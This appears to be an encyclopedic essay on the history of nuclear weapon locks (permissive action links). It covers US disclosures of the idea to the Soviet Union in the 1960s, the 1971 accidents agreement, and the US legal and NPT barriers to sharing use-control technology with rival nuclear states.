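# Sharing nuclear use-control technology with other nuclear-armed states

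## How nuclear weapon locks work and why a state might want a rival to have them

A nuclear weapon lock keeps a warhead from arming, or a missile from launching, until someone enters the right code. The United States began fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. They are part of use control, the devices and procedures that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

American officials began to ask almost immediately whether the United States would be safer if the Soviet Union had locks too. The same question has since come up about Britain, France, Russia, China and Pakistan. Since about 2020, some writers on artificial intelligence have treated this history as a precedent for sharing AI safeguards between rivals. Much of the dispute depends on where a lock sits in a weapon and how much a person must know about the warhead to install one.

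### Safety, security and use control

Weapon engineers keep three problems apart. Nuclear safety guards against accidental detonation, in a plane crash or a fire for instance. Nuclear security guards against theft and unauthorized use, mostly with guards, barriers and the vetting of staff. Use control overlaps with security but starts from a worse position. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, defines it as the chance that an adversary could produce a nuclear explosion after physical security has already failed. (Sandia engineers the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, and Stevens spent a career there on exactly these problems.)

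*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a public US Department of Defense handbook, gives numerical limits for safety. The chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal handling, or one in a million in an accident. Use control has no comparable figure. Engineers can measure a lightning bolt, but the risk from an intruder depends on who the intruder is, so planners work through threat scenarios instead.

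Early bombs needed little of this hardware because crews kept the capsule of nuclear material apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it shortly before use, sometimes in the aircraft on the way to the target. Plummer and Greenwood (1998) point out in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that until then the weapon did not physically exist. From the mid-1950s, designers sealed the nuclear material inside the explosive. This used the material more efficiently and kept the weapon ready at any moment, but it meant that separation no longer protected weapons in storage or on aircraft.

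One safeguard is the environmental sensing device, which lets a weapon arm only after it senses the conditions of a real flight or drop, such as the acceleration of a launch. Stevens traces the device to January 1958, when an Air Force safety group reviewing a new missile warhead warned that a knowledgeable person could set the warhead off on purpose. The group proposed relying on guards to prevent this. Robert Peurifoy, a Sandia engineer, wanted something better than guards and had motion-sensing switches added, mainly to keep friendly troops from arming the warhead by mistake while handling it.

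Such a device has limits, because accidents often resemble real attacks. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. At Goldsboro, North Carolina, in January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in the air, two bombs fell out, and one bomb's parachute opened. A switch that senses only a fall cannot distinguish that fall from a deliberate release. Modern American safety rules therefore require two independent signals, one from the weapon's trajectory and one that a person enters.

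The two-person rule, which needs no hardware, requires at least two authorized people to take part in any handling or use of a nuclear weapon. In the American version, each of them must understand the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong.

Safety, security and use control overlap. For example, an environmental sensing device improves safety by helping to prevent a detonation if a warhead falls off a truck, and it also provides use control by hindering a thief who has the warhead but not the missile. A Department of Defense directive therefore forbids making decisions about any one of the three without considering the effect on the other two.

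All of these measures have to satisfy what American officials call the "always/never rule": a weapon must always work when the President orders its use, and must never detonate otherwise. The two requirements conflict, and engineers have set different standards for them. In the early 1950s an American committee settled on a reliability goal of one failure per hundred uses, which is ten thousand times the probability now allowed for a nuclear detonation in an accident. Even so, soldiers strongly defended the "always" requirement. When Sandia proposed sensing devices for the Jupiter missile that would close the arming circuits during re-entry, an Army officer objected that they might interfere with the Army's own equipment at the critical moment. Sandia's engineers turned the devices around so that they sensed the launch instead, but according to Stevens, the Army never accepted the need for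 them.

### From combination locks to Category F

Use control became urgent in the late 1950s, when the United States was placing nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. Around 1960, American inspectors at allied bases found nuclear-armed aircraft on the runway with German or Turkish pilots in the cockpit. The only visible sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. Fred Iklé, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, had suggested "some form of lock sealed inside the warhead" in October 1958. Stevens thinks this may be the first statement of the idea.

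The result was the permissive action link, or PAL: a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, those of American units as well as those of allies. His order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a memorandum from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, who set out four things a lock might do, in order of technical difficulty:

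- stop a single deranged individual;
- meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
- stop American or allied troops from firing without orders in a crisis or in battle;
- make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign power that had seized it.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a deranged individual and would deter troops from firing without orders. The locks could not yet guarantee that a seized weapon would be useless. Fitting them to every weapon covered by the order would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

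Bombs and longer-range missiles were to get an electromechanical switch that required a preset number to be entered. Where engineers could not fit the switch quickly, they would put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the weapon's arming plug. American permissive action links (PALs) then developed through several categories.

| Type | Code | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits, later more | Blocks access to something the crew needs for arming; with longer codes, two people can each hold half |
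| Category A (early 1960s) | One four-digit code | Electromechanical switch for missiles, which crews operate with a portable device |
| Category B | One four-digit code | Similar switch for bombs, which a crew can operate from the cockpit |
| Category C | Six digits | Limit on wrong tries |
| Category D | Several six-digit codes | Separate codes for unlocking selected weapons, for training and for disabling the weapon |
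| Category F | Twelve digits | Limited tries, disablement after repeated wrong codes, deep integration with the weapon |

Replacement went slowly. In 1981 mechanical locks still protected about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe.

The length of the code matters less for sharing than any other change in the table. Early locks were added to finished weapons, so an American engineer could fully explain a combination lock over a socket to a foreign colleague and reveal only that the warhead has a socket. The idea of a Category A switch is almost as easy to share: it interrupts the arming circuit until someone enters the correct four-digit code.

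Wiesner's memorandum already recommended that future weapons have a lock built directly into their electronics, and that researchers look for ways to make a weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. Later American designs moved in that direction. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, lists two features alongside the PAL. Command disablement lets personnel disable critical parts of the warhead, and active protection systems can detect tampering and disable critical parts in response. Nobody can fully explain such a system without revealing details of the warhead's design, including which parts are critical, where they sit and what happens to the weapon when they fail.

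### Who holds the code

Who can fire a locked weapon depends on who has the code. Under tightly centralized control, the political leadership or a headquarters close to it keeps the code until it orders use. Under delegated control, commanders further down hold the code, or have weapons that need none, and may fire in circumstances the leadership has set in advance.

The same lock works with either arrangement. Wiesner noted that any level of command could hold the combination, down to the American officer guarding the weapon, and that giving it to that officer would make the weapon as ready for use as it was before the lock. Doing so would also give up much of the lock's protection.

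An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, distinguishes authentication codes, which prove that the person giving an order has the legal right to give it, from enabling codes, which physically unlock the missile or the warhead. A crew with an unlocked weapon may be able to fire it without the authority to do so, and a permissive action link (PAL) is meant to prevent this. The barrier can also be in the missile system rather than the warhead, as with American land-based missiles, whose crews need a launch code from outside.

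A government that expects an enemy to destroy its capital or cut its communications in the first minutes of a war has good reason to delegate control of its nuclear weapons, since centralized codes could leave them unusable. But delegation also increases the chance of a war that nobody at the top chose. Arceneaux (2023), in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that letting lower-level commanders use nuclear weapons early in a crisis endangers stability and risks unintended escalation. Another article in War on the Rocks argues that no system can reconcile the flexibility war requires with tight control over the weapons. PALs can at best ease that conflict, because they let a state send weapons out to many bases while holding back the codes, but somebody still has to release the codes in time.

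The American military resisted PALs for years, partly because it feared that a weapon would fail when needed. It came to accept them partly because it could deploy locked weapons in more places without losing control of them. Critics of sharing PALs later made this advantage one of their main objections.

### How one state's accident becomes another's war

Suppose two hostile nuclear-armed states, A and B, are in a crisis when a warhead explodes at an air base in A. A bunker fire caused it, or perhaps an officer set the weapon off deliberately, but the people who could have explained it are dead. A's leaders know that a nuclear explosion has destroyed one of their bases, as they would expect if B had begun a war. They also fear that more warheads are on the way and that they will lose the rest of their force if they wait. They conclude that B has attacked and fire at B, which had done nothing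 but now fires back.

B could also mistake an unauthorized launch by A for a deliberate attack. If a commander in A launches a missile at B without orders, B can detect the missile on radar but cannot tell who ordered the launch. A's leaders might call to say it was a mistake, but they would also say that if they were attacking and wanted to delay B's response.

B could have flawless locks on all its own weapons and still be destroyed in either case, because the locks that would protect it are the ones on A's weapons. The basic case for sharing is that a rival's use control protects a state in a way that its own cannot, so the state may gain by helping the rival even while the two remain enemies. American officials drew on this reasoning in their disclosures to the Soviet Union in 1961–1963. The premise is orthodox and appears in U.S. Air Force doctrine, which warns that unauthorized or accidental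 use might lead to war.

Permissive action links (PALs) would prevent only some versions of this scenario. A needs good safety design to guard against the fire in the bunker, and an environmental sensing device helps because it blocks arming until it detects the conditions of flight. A PAL does more against the rogue officer, provided the officer does not hold the code, and so does the two-person rule. If A has delegated the codes to its commanders, a better lock will not stop the unauthorized launch.

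It is hard to say how likely any of this is. None of the 32 American accidents produced even a partial nuclear detonation, which is reassuring about those weapons. That record is weaker evidence about the safety of a newer arsenal whose designers have less experience, and very little evidence about the risk of officers acting without orders.

### Four kinds of help

A government that accepts the case for sharing still has to decide what to share, and some options reveal far more than others.

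The most limited form of help is a public speech or article that explains what coded locks do and why a state might want them. This costs little, reaches every nuclear-armed state at once, and can fully convey the two-person rule. Specialists can help more by answering questions, reviewing the other state's procedures or commenting on its designs, because they pass on practical judgment that is rarely published. However, they can also reveal more than they intended, which is less likely in a prepared speech.

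Equipment around the weapon, such as fences, alarms, storage vaults and secure vehicles, is mostly for security. It keeps intruders away, and a supplier can often provide it without seeing a warhead.

A lock inside the weapon has to fit the recipient's own design, so the supplier would need to learn how that warhead works, and the recipient would learn something about how the supplier builds its own warheads. How much each state would learn depends on the lock. Fitting a combination lock to an outside cover takes a few measurements, while a lock like Category F would require the two states' weapon designers to work on the same warhead.

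## What the United States told the Soviet Union, 1961–1971

Between 1961 and 1963 the United States let the Soviet Union know, through a magazine article, a speech and conversations between scientists, that it was putting coded locks on its nuclear weapons, and why. As far as the record shows, the United States shared only concepts and unclassified literature. Some later accounts mention "designs", but little evidence supports this, and there is no sign that any lock or other equipment changed hands.

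### A magazine article and a missile crisis

The first disclosure was an article written with help from the Pentagon and published in 1961 in the *Saturday Evening Post*, a mass-circulation American magazine. The United States had little hardware to disclose at the time. Sandia showed Congress a prototype of its electromechanical lock that spring, and Kennedy did not order locks fitted in Europe until 1962.

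Both governments already had reason to worry about accidents. Kennedy had learned of more than 60 incidents involving American nuclear weapons. According to a second-hand account, Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, admitted that his forces had once had to destroy an erratic missile in flight over Alaska. If the account is true, American radar crews came close to facing the problem described in the previous section, seeing a missile without being able to tell who had ordered it.

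The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 raised the question of who in the Soviet command could fire the missiles in Cuba. On 24 October Khrushchev told William Knox, an American businessman visiting Moscow, that Soviet officers controlled the weapons and that only he could order their use. Washington could not check this. It also did not know that Soviet troops on the island had nuclear warheads for short-range weapons, or that a Soviet submarine that American destroyers forced to the surface on 27 October was carrying a nuclear torpedo. As far as historians know, neither the troops nor the submarine's crew needed a code from Moscow to use these weapons.

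Afterwards, the Kennedy administration was struck that the Soviet Union had not ordered a full alert of its missile forces. According to the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who reconstructed the episode in the journal *Survival* in 1987, the administration attributed this restraint partly to Soviet leaders' lack of confidence in their own command and control. In his account, this is why Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, decided to make Moscow aware of the American permissive action link (PAL).

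American officials based the decision on their belief that the Kremlin did not fully trust its own controls. They may have misread the Soviet restraint. Soviet long-range missiles were few in 1962 and slow to prepare for launch, and an alert might have provoked the American strike it was meant to deter. Either reason would explain why there was no Soviet alert, even if Soviet leaders had no doubts about command.

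Locks were one of several ideas for reducing the risk of war that the administration pursued that winter. On 12 December 1962 it submitted a working paper to the disarmament conference in Geneva listing measures that governments could adopt together or one at a time, including a direct communications link between major capitals. According to *Hot Line Agreement* (1963), an account of the treaty that created the link, the United States proposed reserving it for emergencies, not all of which needed to be specified in advance. The link let leaders explain an accident to each other but did not make one less likely.

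### The speech in Ann Arbor

John McNaughton, a lawyer who worked for McNamara at the Defense Department, gave the main public account of the locks a week later, on 19 December 1962, at an international arms control symposium at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. He described the American PAL system in general terms. American officials pointed the speech out to Soviet diplomats, so they probably had Moscow in mind as one of its audiences.

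From the American disclosures, a Soviet weapon engineer would have learned that coded locks existed, what they were for, and that the United States was fitting them to weapons it expected to use in a war. The last point may have been the most valuable. Soviet officers had as much reason as American ones to fear that a locked weapon would fail when needed, so it would have helped them to know that a rival with a large arsenal had studied the problem and gone ahead.

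A general description leaves out most of what an engineer needs to build a good lock, such as where to interrupt the arming circuit, how to stop someone from wiring around the switch, and how to get codes to hundreds of bases without losing or leaking them. The Soviet Union would have had to work these out for its own warheads.

The speech also gave Washington a way to reassure Moscow about American weapons. Moscow strongly opposed any West German access to nuclear weapons, and the first PALs were going onto weapons assigned to allied aircraft, among others. By describing the locks, McNaughton was telling the Soviet Union that a German pilot could not start a nuclear war alone. Whether or not he intended this, a government could have given the same speech purely to reassure a rival about its own weapons, so the speech is weaker evidence of a wish to improve Soviet controls than it looks.

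### Dubrovnik, Chicago and a film

The contacts in 1963 went a little further because they allowed questions. The Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957, bring together scientists from rival states, officially as private individuals, to discuss arms control. At the 1963 conference in Dubrovnik, Yugoslavia, American scientists reportedly explained the PAL system to their Soviet counterparts with the Kennedy administration's approval. Americans and Soviets also discussed the subject at a meeting in Chicago that year.

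These conversations went further than describing an idea in public but stopped short of expert advice. A Soviet scientist could ask why the Americans had chosen a code over a key, or what happened after a wrong entry, and might learn something that was not in McNaughton's speech. But the Americans were not reviewing Soviet plans or commenting on a Soviet lock. Direct contacts between the two countries' weapon laboratories began only in the late 1980s.

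The United States also reportedly made a film about the two-person rule available to the Soviets. If so, the film may have conveyed more usable knowledge than anything said about locks, since the rule needs no hardware.

Later accounts may mention "designs" because the wording drifted. An American who explained how PALs work may have been said in one retelling to have shared the PAL system, and in the next to have shared PAL technology, which sounds like hardware or blueprints. The first locks were also such simple switches that a thorough explanation of one comes close to a rough sketch. Private conversations leave poor records, so nobody can rule out that an American scientist made an informal drawing. But sharing a working design would have required a decision to release secret weapon information to the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War, and no such decision has come to light.

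### The argument inside the American government

The Defense Department concluded that Soviet knowledge of the locks served American security. Caldwell attributes this to a belief that both countries would benefit if political leaders in Moscow had central control over Soviet nuclear weapons. This is the basic case for sharing from the previous section, applied to the United States' most dangerous rival.

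Opponents started from the same fact as supporters, the absence of a Soviet missile alert in October 1962. If the Kremlin had held back because it did not trust its crews to wait for orders, locks would remove that worry. In the next crisis, Soviet leaders could attach the warheads, bring the whole missile force to full alert and keep the codes in Moscow. American leaders would then face a force ready to fire at once. This is an early case of the readiness effect, the possibility that better locks lead a state to keep its weapons on higher alert. In the opponents' view, the United States was proposing to fix the poor Soviet controls that had just benefited it.

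The objection is serious. A missile force on alert with locks is safer than the same force on alert without them, but it is not obviously safer than a force that is not on alert at all. The objection therefore depends on whether Soviet leaders would have kept their missiles off alert for long without locks, which looks doubtful in hindsight. Later in the 1960s the Soviet Union deployed large numbers of missiles that could stand fueled in underground silos, which made its force far more ready regardless of what the Americans had said about locks. Once that change was coming, the realistic choice was whether the ready missiles would have good or poor controls. Officials in 1962 could not be sure how soon the change would come.

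Officials also expected a political backlash at home if the public learned that the government was helping the Soviet Union control its nuclear weapons, and the speech came only two months after the Cuban missile crisis. The channels they used reduced this risk because a magazine article and a symposium speech were also addressed to Americans, the Pugwash scientists were formally private citizens, and none of this needed money from Congress or a signed agreement.

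Because the United States had not formally offered anything, the Soviet Union did not have to reply, and Washington had no agreed way to find out whether Soviet engineers had used what they heard. It also could not ask to inspect Soviet locks, since it had not supplied them.

### From quiet disclosure to open discussion

The idea of doing more came up again in 1965, when a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, concluded that the United States should consider helping Britain, France and the Soviet Union develop certain devices for their weapons. President Johnson had asked the committee to study the spread of nuclear weapons after China's first test. A censor removed the name of one kind of device from the declassified text but left "safety devices" next to the gap. A member of the committee recalled in an interview that it had considered providing PALs to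 other nuclear-armed states, so Caldwell thinks it plausible that the missing term is PAL, which is a reasonable guess. If it is right, a senior advisory group was willing to go beyond describing locks to the Soviet Union and help it develop them, though the group recommended only that the government consider this. There is no evidence that the government then gave the Soviet Union any such help.

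*Newsweek* reported on the sharing in 1969, long before historians studied it. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, remarked on how simple the concept was.

Schelling's remark helps explain why the United States could share the idea so easily. One speech was enough to convey it, and it gave an enemy little to exploit. But its simplicity also makes it harder to credit the United States with what happened next, because Soviet engineers, who had built thermonuclear weapons and launched the first satellite, hardly needed Americans to give them the idea of a lock.

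### The agreement of 1971

According to one common account, the United States offered its lock technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. The claim has a basis in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the two countries negotiated limits on their long-range nuclear forces.

Accidental war came up early in those talks. At a plenary session in May 1970, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, had to discuss launch on warning, the practice of firing missiles when sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has landed. He told the Soviet delegation that private individuals and members of Congress had suggested it but the administration had not considered it. A state that launches on warning depends heavily on its rival's controls, because one unauthorized missile from the rival could lead it to fire its whole force.

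The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) describes the two working groups the delegations then set up, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the hot line. Both had draft agreements by the summer of 1971. The National Security Council's *SALT Agreement on Measures to Prevent Accidental War* (1971), a pair of White House memos from early August, authorized Smith to tell the Soviets that the United States would conclude the accidents agreement without waiting for the rest of SALT. The United States could not sign until it had consulted its allies and Congress. The two governments signed on 30 September.

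Most of the agreement is about what each side must tell the other:

- Article 1 commits each side to maintain and improve its own arrangements against accidental or unauthorized use, "as it deems necessary".
- Article 2 requires immediate notice of an accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could create a risk of war. The state that owns the weapon must try to render it harmless or destroy it.
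- Article 3 requires notice when warning systems detect unidentified objects, or when there are signs of interference with those systems, if this could create a risk of war.
- Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches that will go beyond a state's own territory in the direction of the other.
- Article 5 covers other unexplained nuclear incidents, in which each side must act so as to reduce the chance that the other misreads it.

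Only Article 1 deals directly with use control, and it lets each government decide what controls its weapons need. It does not mention locks or any exchange of technology, and it gives neither side a right to inspect the other's arrangements. Article 7 provides for consultations, so the two governments could have raised the subject later, but they were not obliged to.

The agreement would help somewhat in the scenario from the previous section, in which a warhead explodes at an air base and nobody knows why. Article 2 would require the state that owned the warhead to report the accident at once over an existing communications line. The other state would still have to decide whether to believe the report, but the owner's earlier promise to report accidents would make it a little easier to believe.

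The evidence for an offer of locks comes from Sidney Graybeal, one of the American negotiators. According to Caldwell's report of his account, the United States was prepared to give the Soviet Union information about PALs during these negotiations, but did not because the Soviet representatives showed no interest. Being prepared to share information is much less than offering technology. The two August memos do not mention locks, but this is only weak evidence against an offer because they deal with how to conclude the agreement, not with everything the delegations had discussed.

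Graybeal's account does not explain why the Soviets were not interested. The Soviet Union may already have had locks it was satisfied with. Its delegates may have been unwilling to discuss their country's controls, because even asking about American locks could reveal what the Soviet Union lacked. Or they may have suspected a trick, since a rival who knows how a lock works might be able to defeat it.

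### Did the Soviet Union copy the idea?

The Soviet Union fitted locks to its nuclear weapons, probably by the end of the 1960s. One of the main sources for that date is the work on Soviet nuclear control by Stephen Meyer, an American specialist on the Soviet military. The Soviet Union appears to have put PAL-type locks on its shorter-range weapons and comparable mechanical and electronic locks on its long-range ones.

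Marshal Vladimir Tolubko, who commanded the Soviet missile forces from 1972 to 1985, confirmed part of this in articles from the mid-1980s. He acknowledged that the Soviets had received the early American information and that modern Soviet missile systems had automated functions much like those of a PAL.

Tolubko was writing at a time of widespread fear of nuclear war, so he had a motive to describe his forces as tightly controlled. But events in 1991 support his claim that Soviet weapons had locks. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine physically held one of the largest nuclear arsenals in the world but could not use it, because the weapons depended on codes and a command system that Russia controlled. Long-range Soviet weapons therefore had locks of some kind by then, but this does not show when the Soviet Union installed them.

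It is much harder to show that the American disclosures caused any of this. The disclosures came in 1961–1963 and the locks seem to have followed within a few years, but that timing is equally consistent with Soviet engineers responding to their own problems. Soviet leaders had always been anxious to keep the armed forces under party control, and they had a new reason to want locks once missiles began to stand ready with their warheads attached. The idea was simple enough that Soviet engineers could have thought of it themselves.

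Tolubko's acknowledgment shows that the message arrived, but not that anyone who designed Soviet locks used it. The message could have mattered in smaller ways, for example by helping a Soviet official who already wanted locks argue against reluctant generals, or by bringing forward a decision that was coming anyway. American influence on the locks is plausible but unproven without Soviet records of the decision, which could settle the matter if they showed who proposed the locks and whether the proposal cited the Americans.

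The absence of any accidental nuclear detonation in the Soviet Union, which some supporters of sharing have cited as a success, is also weak evidence. No such detonation is known from before 1961 either, when the Soviet Union had received no American advice about locks.

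## The legal barriers, and how Britain and France were helped despite them

As far as the record shows, everything American officials told the Soviet Union about the locks on American nuclear weapons was unclassified. To share classified information, they would have needed a legal way to do so under the Atomic Energy Act, which makes it a crime to give foreigners most information about how nuclear weapons work. Since 1970 they have also had to consider the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which the United States promised not to help other countries get the bomb.

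The Act lets allies receive secrets that rivals cannot, while the treaty distinguishes mainly between countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 and those that had not. The Act therefore restricts help for Russia or China, but the treaty barely does. Both restrict help for Pakistan.

### How the Atomic Energy Act made room for allies

The original Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946, created a legal category called Restricted Data. It covers all data on making or using atomic weapons and on producing the material for them, except what the government has chosen to release. Information can fall into this category without anyone marking a document, so an engineer's idea for a new way to interrupt a warhead's arming circuit is Restricted Data even before she writes it down.

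The 1946 Act made no exception for allies, so it cut Britain off from American nuclear weapons information. British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos during the war, and the United States had promised Britain that the partnership would continue, but most members of Congress did not know about the promises when they passed the Act.

Amendments in 1954 created the first exceptions. Section 144 let the civilian atomic agency share Restricted Data on reactors and fuel, though not on weapon design. The Defense Department could share some facts about weapons with allies for purposes such as joint war planning and training, as long as those facts revealed nothing important about the nuclear components. A defense official certifies that a package of material he wants released meets this condition in a letter from the later 1950s, held in a document collection kept by the human rights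 group ICAAD.

The 1954 Act also set up a category called Formerly Restricted Data, for information on the military use of weapons. Despite its name, this information is still secret, and the United States cannot give it to another country without a formal agreement. Most weapon data is either Restricted Data or Formerly Restricted Data, including some on safety, security and firing systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2005 report *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*.

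The change that mattered most for Britain came in 1958. Congress allowed the President to exchange Restricted Data on weapon design itself, under several conditions:

- The other country has made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons".
- It needs the data to improve its ability to design, develop or build weapons.
- It contributes substantially to mutual defense under an international arrangement.
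- The President finds that the exchange carries no unreasonable risk.
- The two governments conclude an agreement for cooperation under section 123 of the Act, which has to wait before Congress until it can take effect.

The 1958 amendment introduced the "substantial progress" requirement, although the Congressional Research Service dates it to 1954. Britain was the only country that met it. The congressional committee behind the amendment said that a few test explosions would not be enough. A partner also needed its own laboratories, factories and test site, and the ability to build a variety of weapons. France, which first tested a bomb in 1960, was excluded.

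Section 91c governs transfers of hardware. A lock counts as a non-nuclear part of a weapon, so the recipient must again have made substantial progress, and the transfer is supposed to improve its forces' training and readiness. The Atomic Energy Commission cleared American diplomats to negotiate with France partly under this rule, with the aim of improving French forces' "state of training and operational readiness", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks.

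These conditions are poorly suited to use control. The basic case for sharing locks is about rivals, but the Act permits sharing only with allies whose weapons the United States wants to improve. To give Moscow a secret about locks, a President would have had to certify that Moscow was contributing to American defense and needed the secret to build better weapons. Under the hardware rule, the purpose of a transfer is readiness, which is what critics of sharing fear.

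Unclassified advice needs none of this, but an expert has to know which facts are unclassified. Weapon design information is secret from the moment it is created, so a wrong guess could lead to prison. In 1986 Sandia issued guidance on which facts about permissive action links (PALs) were unclassified. The length of a Category F code is public, for instance, but how the lock disables the weapon, which would teach a foreign engineer far more, is not.

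In 1978 Congress tightened the rules for civil nuclear trade. A non-nuclear-weapon state that signs a section 123 agreement must now accept international inspections of all its peaceful nuclear activities (full-scope safeguards). Agreements also commit partners to protect nuclear material physically and not to enrich or reprocess American-supplied material without consent, as the New Paradigms Forum's *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* explains. The President can waive these requirements, but in 2005 the Congressional Research Service could find no case of a President waiving full-scope safeguards. The United States later made an exception for India.

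The 1978 law also cut off exports of nuclear material, equipment and sensitive technology to any non-nuclear-weapon state that the President finds has exploded a nuclear device since March of that year. Pakistan tested nuclear devices in 1998.

Export controls can restrict ordinary goods too. The Commerce Department keeps a list of foreign organizations to which American exports require a license, and in 2005 it included Pakistan's main weapon laboratory and its atomic energy commission. Under rules from 1990, the department can also require a license for goods it would not normally control if they might end up in nuclear weapon work. The United States also had an unwritten policy of supplying nothing to nuclear facilities that are closed to international inspectors. All three would have applied to a security camera that anyone can buy in a shop, if it was meant for a Pakistani warhead store.

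### What the treaty forbids

Under Article I of the NPT, each nuclear-weapon state promises not to give nuclear weapons, or control over them, "to any recipient whatsoever". It also promises not "in any way to assist, encourage, or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or control over them.

The ban on transfer covers all recipients, including other nuclear-weapon states, so the United States may not give Britain a finished warhead. Sri Lanka thought this needed to be stated explicitly, and at the treaty's 1985 review conference it asked for the final document to confirm that Article I ruled out transfers between nuclear-weapon states. The ban on assistance forbids much more, but it applies only to help for non-nuclear-weapon states.

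Under the treaty, a country counts as a nuclear-weapon state if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which first tested a bomb in October 1964. Pakistan can never qualify, however many warheads it builds. It has not signed the treaty, so it never promised to refuse help, but the United States' promise not to help covers every non-nuclear-weapon state, whether or not that state has signed.

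The treaty does not mention locks. Whether the United States may give Pakistan one depends on what "control" and "manufacture" mean.

On a narrow reading, control is the power to fire. Britain's delegate took roughly this view during the negotiations, arguing that proliferation happens when a country can fire nuclear weapons without the explicit decision of a nuclear-weapon state. On a broad reading, control includes any influence over how the weapons are used, such as a say in planning. Anna Hood (2026), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, went through the negotiating record to see which meaning the negotiators had agreed on. She was asking whether the United States may keep bombs in allied countries and train allied pilots to drop them, but the meaning of control matters for locks as well.

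Hood found no agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union settled the text between themselves in 1966 and 1967, and American negotiators deliberately sought wording loose enough to protect NATO's arrangements without making the Soviet Union endorse them. The United States gave the Soviet Union its interpretation in April 1967. The Soviet Union never explicitly accepted it, and the United States did not publish it until eight days after the treaty opened for signature, by which time 56 countries had signed. A Swedish diplomat said decades later that Sweden had signed without knowing of it. Hood concludes that the negotiating history, the plain words and later practice do not settle most of the dispute, though she thinks the treaty clearly still applies in wartime.

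American lawyers therefore cannot appeal to an agreed definition of control to decide whether the United States may give Pakistan a lock for its weapons. On this point, the argument for permitting it is stronger. Pakistan already controls its weapons, and the United States cannot transfer control that it does not have. The best reply is that the ban on assistance also covers helping a country acquire control, and that a government acquires some when it becomes able to stop its own officers from firing. That reading is possible, but it stretches a clause that the negotiators wrote with allied control of American weapons in mind.

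"Manufacture" is harder to interpret. The Congressional Research Service reads the negotiating history as supporting a broad meaning that covers the whole effort to acquire a weapon, and thinks this would presumably include help with command and control, including PALs. On a narrow reading, adding a lock to a finished warhead is not manufacture, because it only restricts who can use an existing weapon.

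Whether supplying a lock counts as helping to build a bomb should probably depend on the type of lock. Someone who supplies a combination lock for an outside cover has not helped to build a bomb in any ordinary sense. With a Category F lock, however, the engineers would have worked inside the warhead, and it would be hard to convince a court or an annoyed ally that they had taken no part in making it.

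In 2005 the State Department had no public legal opinion on what would violate Article I. Its lawyers had looked to precedents in domestic law and used a rule of thumb that help is legally riskier the closer it comes to the weapon. Nobody applies the treaty so broadly that food aid counts as assistance, even though food aid frees money for warheads.

### Four kinds of help, two recipients

The table shows how the general rules would apply if an American official wanted to provide each of the four kinds of help to Russia or China, and to Pakistan. It does not cover any special program that Congress might authorize.

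| Kind of help | Russia or China: American law | Russia or China: treaty | Pakistan: American law | Pakistan: treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing an idea in public | Allowed if unclassified | No bar | Allowed if unclassified | No bar in practice |
| Expert advice | Allowed if unclassified | No bar | Allowed if unclassified | Disputed if it concerns the weapon itself |
| Equipment around a weapon | May need export licenses | No bar | Licenses harder to get | Usually accepted, disputed at the edges |
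| A lock inside a weapon | Barred without a defense agreement | No bar on the usual reading | Barred without a defense agreement | Disputed |

With Russia or China, the official could start by repeating the Ann Arbor speech. She could then send an expert to answer questions using only unclassified facts, though the Energy Department might want to approve the trip because it regulates exports of nuclear know-how. She could also supply fences and vaults, given the money and licenses. But she could not share the lock itself, because although both countries have made substantial progress in developing atomic weapons, neither contributes to the defense of the United States. The treaty would give an opponent of sharing little support, since a lock is neither a weapon nor control over one, and the treaty's ban on assistance does not cover help to China.

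With Pakistan, even the expert's visit can raise legal questions. A talk on how to vet guards is easy to defend, but a comment on a Pakistani lock design brings in the argument about "manufacture", even if the expert reveals no secrets. Congress plainly did not think the NPT ruled out all help. A law for fiscal year 2003 made it American policy to encourage India and Pakistan, in ways consistent with the NPT, to set up modern systems to protect their nuclear devices from theft and unauthorized use. The law did not specify which kinds of help were consistent with the treaty, and lawyers in the Bush administration were already arguing about that.

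On sharing use-control technology with Pakistan, the Congressional Research Service doubted that the country had made "substantial progress" in the sense Congress intended. That doubt looks debatable, since Pakistan has tested nuclear weapons. The stronger obstacle is the requirement that American data be necessary to improve the recipient's bombs, which no President would want to certify for Pakistan.

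The legal barrier to helping Russia or China is high, but the United States could remove it on its own by passing a law to change the Atomic Energy Act. Amending the treaty, by contrast, would take the consent of other governments.

### Britain, where the law was no obstacle

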